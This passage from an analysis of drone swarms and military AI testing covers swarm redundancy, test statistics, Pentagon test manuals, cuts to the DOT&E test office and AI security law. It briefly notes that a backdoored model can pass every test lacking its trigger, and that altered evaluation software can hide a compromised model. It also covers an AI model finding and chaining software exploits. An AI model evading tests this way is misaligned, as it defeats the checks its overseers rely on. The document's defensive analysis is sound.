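Supporters of swarms argue that a group is harder to stop than a single aircraft. If a mission needs 40 drones and the army sends 50, the swarm can lose ten and still succeed. The spare drones are good protection against gunfire, crashes and dead batteries, and fair protection against the capture of a few drones, as long as the others can ignore the captured ones.

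Rerouting messages through other drones is a strong defense against jamming. Suppose each link between two drones fails 20 percent of the time, and three other drones could each relay a message between them. Each relay needs two working links, so it succeeds 64 percent of the time. If all the links fail independently, the chance that the direct link and all three relays fail is 0.2 × 0.36³, or just under 1 percent. A jammer that covers the whole area would break several links at once, so the real improvement would be smaller. Rerouting also depends on the relays passing the message on, which a compromised drone might not do.

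Neither reply protects against a shared flaw. For that, an army needs drones of different designs. Suppose it replaces 1,000 identical drones with 500 each of two designs, and each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a disabling flaw. The average loss is still ten drones, but the chance of losing all of them falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The chance of losing at least half rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Most commanders would probably accept this trade-off, since half a force can often still be useful.

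Using different drone designs in a swarm helps only if they differ in the parts that have flaws. Two drones with different wings and the same autopilot software share that software's flaws. Even separately designed programs can fail under the same conditions, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors did in the dark.

Mixed fleets also bring back the risk of mismatches between designs, such as two designs measuring height differently, and these are more dangerous when the drones fly close together. A common message format reduces such misunderstandings, but if every design uses the same code to read the messages, a flaw in that code affects them all. An army can avoid some of this risk by having each supplier write its own message-reading code to one published standard, then testing the combinations. It can also keep the designs in separate groups that don't communicate, which limits how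 far an infection spreads but reduces cooperation.

### A wider attack surface or more harm per breach?

Swarms increase both the attack surface and the harm a single breach can do, but the increase in harm matters more. The attack surface grows modestly, because each drone accepts messages from its neighbours and has to hold keys for checking them. The harm from one breach can be multiplied by up to the number of drones in the swarm if they follow each other's commands without verifying them, share a key or run the same flawed software.

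Designers can control much of that. Individual signatures, limits on what one member may order the others to do, and an independent way to detect obstacles would each block some of the attacks described here. Where the main threat is jamming or gunfire, a swarm with these protections could be safer than the same number of separate drones. The case against swarms is strongest for cheap ones, because their makers have the most reason to leave these protections out.

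The evidence comes almost entirely from proofs and simulations, because armies have hardly used true swarms in combat. Ukraine uses systems in which one operator controls many drones. These avoid some of the problems that arise between swarm members but concentrate others in the ground station. An intruder there could redirect the whole group without feeding any drone false data about its neighbours.

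## Testing: what can be shown before a system is used

An army usually has to decide whether to field a drone or a swarm before it has much evidence from combat. Trials on a range can supply some evidence, but only about the conditions the testers chose, and an enemy will look for conditions they did not test.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers fly a drone 300 times and it never fails. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a rare fault may not appear in 300 flights. If the flights' outcomes are independent, the chance of 300 flights without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 percent, this is about 4.9 percent. A drone with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would therefore pass less than 5 percent of the time, so the trials support, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 percent.

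For any large number of trials, n, the same reasoning gives a simple formula, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, if all n trials succeed

Low failure rates take many test flights to demonstrate. A limit of one failure in 1,000 flights takes 3,000 flights without a failure, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000. To support a limit of one in 100, testers need 300 flights if none fails and about 473 if one does.

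Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. More than half of the sorties by Jajcay's team in the Donbas missed their targets or never reached them, so a 1 percent limit on misses would be unrealistic for such drones. That limit makes more sense for a specific and serious failure, such as attacking a vehicle that the crew did not select.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Testers could have run a Patriot battery 300 times for eight hours each without losing a target to the clock error, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed.

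### When the enemy chooses the conditions

A failure rate from mixed trials is an average:

average failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i, and wᵢ is the share of flights made in that condition. Suppose a drone always fails in smoke at dusk and never fails otherwise, and that one flight in 200 meets smoke at dusk. The average failure rate is then 0.5 percent. The chance that 300 test flights all miss smoke at dusk, and so produce no failures, is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. Testers who saw no failures would conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, which is true of the average. But an enemy who makes smoke and attacks at dusk raises the failure rate to 100 percent.

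Testers can reduce this problem by testing each condition separately. With 20 conditions and 300 flights in each, that takes 6,000 flights. They can also look for combinations of conditions that cause faults. Ten factors, such as light, height and weather, with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings. This finds any fault that always appears when two settings occur together, but it can miss one that needs three settings or appears only occasionally.

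Testers need people who try to make the system fail, because no list of natural conditions will include a patch that an enemy designs for one particular model.

### How updates reopen the question

The 300 flights are evidence about one version of the software. If the maker updates it every month, repeating the trials takes 3,600 flights a year. With hand-written code, engineers can sometimes show that a change can't affect certain parts, and repeat only the tests of the parts it could affect. The effects of retraining are harder to contain because it may change every number in a model. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's training for darkness made one detector worse in most other conditions.

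A firm can also pass by submitting many versions of a system. Suppose it submits 20, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and each gets 300 new trials. Any one version has a 4.9 percent chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63 percent. Testers should therefore count the failed attempts and make the successful version pass again.

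An accurate simulator makes repeated trials cheaper. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe the simulator built to test the F-35 fighter in combat scenarios too costly or dangerous to fly. The Pentagon abandoned the first design, and the second became a model for other simulators. But it came into use only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it revealed cost more to fix.

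### Trials, attacks and proofs

Statistical trials suit parts whose correct behaviour nobody can define exactly, such as a recognition model. Two other methods provide evidence that trials can't.

A red team that takes over the drone has proved that a weakness exists. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because another team with more time or a better idea might have succeeded.

A formal proof shows that a program obeys a stated rule for every input the proof's assumptions allow. Suppose the imagined drone's permission to attack depends on five yes-or-no facts: whether the link works, whether the crew has approved the target, whether the camera still has it in view, whether the estimated position error is under 50 metres, and whether the time limit has passed. A computer can check all 32 (2⁵) combinations and confirm that the drone never attacks without approval, leaving no unchecked combination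 for an enemy to exploit. Real programs have far more states, but similar methods can cover very large numbers of them.

The proof depends on its assumptions. If forged satellite signals make the drone underestimate its position error, the program can follow the rule and still attack in the wrong place. Proofs are also much less useful for recognition, because nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels. Researchers can sometimes prove that no faint change to one specific picture alters a model's answer, but that proof doesn't apply to other pictures or to a large printed patch.

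| Evidence | What it establishes | What can undermine it | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical trials | A probable limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | New conditions or a new version | Recognition, navigation and whole missions |
| Red-team attack | That a particular attack works | A more skilled or patient enemy, if the team found nothing | Seams, radio links and ground stations |
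| Formal proof | That a rule always holds under stated assumptions | A false assumption or a badly chosen rule | Signature checks, message handling and permission to attack |

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It took effect in December 2024.

Much of the manual concerns data. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold a fourth so that developers can't tune the model to it. This fourth dataset must share no examples with the others, represent real operations, and include unfamiliar conditions, and it should grow over time. The manual tells programme offices to write contracts that give testers access to the developer's training data and the trained model.

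The manual also requires tests of how well a system survives attacks, including poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it. Testers must examine the model together with the other components and the people who use it, including whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and can react to it. This could expose some failures that occur where these parts interact. Testing for poisoning can still miss a backdoor, since a backdoored model can pass every test that lacks its trigger.

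Testing continues after the system enters service. Each programme needs criteria for when a change requires new tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance gets worse. They could use the same process to check whether a weapon regains permission to attack too early when jamming pauses.

The manual sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. Test agencies decide what is adequate, which is reasonable for rules that cover everything from missile defences to small drones, but two programmes can comply with very different amounts of evidence. A larger gap is that the 2024 text excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature, so it does not cover the language models that the Pentagon uses in Maven.

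Newer guidance covers earlier stages of development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals with machines that act with little or no human involvement. According to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026), the Pentagon issued a manual in March 2026 on cyber testing during development for all its systems.

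### A smaller test office

As the rules grew, the Pentagon cut the staff of DOT&E, the independent office that wrote Manual 5000.101 and oversees the services' tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his finding of "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

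The size of the cut depends on what one counts. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, whereas Scanlon gives 126. The later, partial recovery was uneven. In the same breakdown, the cyber assessment group fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9, while the land warfare group fell from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January.

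The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts. The armed services' own test agencies still carry out the trials, but fewer people now check whether those trials are adequate, and a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to accept an easy test.

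Outsiders can check less too. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, protested in August 2026 that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's separate office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

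### The AI security law

Congress has moved in the other direction on security. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act became law on 18 December 2025. Its successor had not been finished by September 2026, when POGO reported that the House and Senate were about to negotiate a common text.

Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems, and called for a report by 31 August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy has to address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline.

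The next section of the act, Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), applies to contractors. It requires a security framework for AI, which the Pentagon must write into its purchasing rules. The framework covers insider threats, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. It applies to a model's training data and parameters, and to the software used to judge whether the model is trustworthy. An intruder who altered that software could make a compromised model appear to pass its tests.

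Section 1513 requires a progress update after 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework itself. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so officials have considerable room to keep the requirements light.

Both sections are mainly about keeping attackers out, but a model that nobody has tampered with can still fail in fog. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a separate provision that calls for performance standards and test procedures for AI models by June 2027. These might fill the gap that Manual 5000.101 leaves for generative AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubts that the Pentagon will apply this provision with as much concern for safety as the text suggests, but sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

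### Test ranges with jamming

A small drone company may struggle to get even basic evidence of how its equipment handles jamming. In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, took five companies to a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. The companies brought drones and radios, and testers tried to jam their navigation and command links. According to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025), most of the firms had never flown their equipment outside a laboratory before.

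The drones struggled at first to hold targets and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several firms had made progress by the end of the four days. The officials had expected failures and wanted to see whether engineers could return the next day with something better. This is useful evidence against an enemy who adapts, because it measures how fast a firm can repair a weakness as well as how many weaknesses it has today, but four days is far too short to establish a failure rate.

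The unit wants such tests to happen all the time, with engineers working beside soldiers. It set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to identify the obstacles. One is that testers need approval to interfere with GPS or communications, under rules from the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The rules are reasonable, since jamming GPS for a test can also disrupt airliners and ambulances several kilometres away.

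Access to ranges has since improved. In August 2026 the Army opened four American ranges and a site in Morocco to private companies (Smith 2026, *ATEC Opens Army Test Ranges to Industry*). By October the Air Force was joining the effort (Seck 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*). A firm with a place on a range may still need separate permission to jam signals there. The most informative trials would also let jammer operators change their methods once a drone begins to cope.

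### AI that finds software flaws

AI can now do some of a red team's work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had similar tools. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

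*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better.

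The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several other AI tools when they tried the new model, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

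The curl result suggests that repeated searches can remove most of the flaws that models of similar ability would find, although a stronger model may find more. A weapon's maker can search before the weapon enters service, using source code that the enemy may not have. Access to the code gives the maker no advantage with open-source software such as PX4 or ArduPilot, which anyone can read.

Finding a flaw protects a weapon only after someone installs the fix. Publishing a fix may also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. Suppose that, after a fix is released, an attacker needs 10 days to write an exploit and an army needs 100 days to update all its drones. The last drones are exposed for 90 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, their exposure rises to 99 days. If the army cuts its update time to 20 days, exposure falls to 10 days against the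 slower attacker and 19 against the faster one. For a fleet that updates slowly, most of the exposure comes from the delay in patching.

AI may increase the danger by making more flaws worth exploiting. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used Mythos Preview, reported that it combined minor bugs into a serious attack. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to such models would require much faster patching to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

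Weapons can receive fixes quickly. Schmidt and colleagues mention that the Navy updated Aegis software on a ship at sea in 2024. But many weapons spend long periods disconnected, and someone has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else. Nobody seems to have published how long it typically takes to patch American weapons. An attacker has to reach a flaw to exploit it, so ground stations and suppliers' networks probably need the fastest patching.

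### Speed against assurance

The case for speed starts with the harm done by waiting. Near Pokrovsk in 2024, several villages fell before their defenders adapted to a new Russian drone frequency. A model that passed every test against last spring's camouflage may be of little use by autumn. The test office accepted part of this argument before the cuts, predicting in slides that the side that improves its software "most rapidly & reliably" would have the advantage in future wars (DOT&E, 2024).

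The case for skipping tests can be strong, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an army flies 1,000 strike drones a day, 200 of them hit their targets, and an update would raise this to 300. Delaying the update for a week of testing would then mean 700 fewer hits. If the update has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that grounds every drone for a week, skipping the tests would lose an average of 28 hits (2 percent of 1,400). On these numbers, the army should release the update at once.

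The calculation assumes that the flaw causes failures at random and that the only harm is a missed target. An enemy who discovers the flaw can wait to exploit it until the first day of an offensive, when grounding the fleet could deprive the army of far more than 1,400 hits. Other flaws might reveal the crews' positions or make drones attack their own side.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that inadequate testing can also delay the use of new equipment, because soldiers hesitate to rely on a machine that nobody has shown to work under jamming. Schmidt ran the test office when it issued Manual 5000.101 and naturally values its work, but the argument is plausible, since soldiers who see one drone fly into their own trench may not use the others.

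An army at war can combine speed with some assurance by releasing an update in stages. If 100 drones a day fly with the new software, three days produce 300 flights in real conditions, against the jammers the enemy is using that week. If a particular fault appears on none of those flights, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that it affects no more than about 1 percent of flights. Crews have to be able to recognise the fault, which is difficult when jamming produces the same symptoms. An enemy who already knows of a weakness can also wait to exploit it until the whole fleet has the update.

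Different parts of a drone can also be updated at different speeds. A new radio frequency or a model retrained on new camouflage can go out within days if the worst likely result is a miss. The code that checks signatures and decides when the drone may attack should change rarely, and it is small enough for formal proof. This works only if a fast update can't alter this code, so the barrier between the two needs its own red team.
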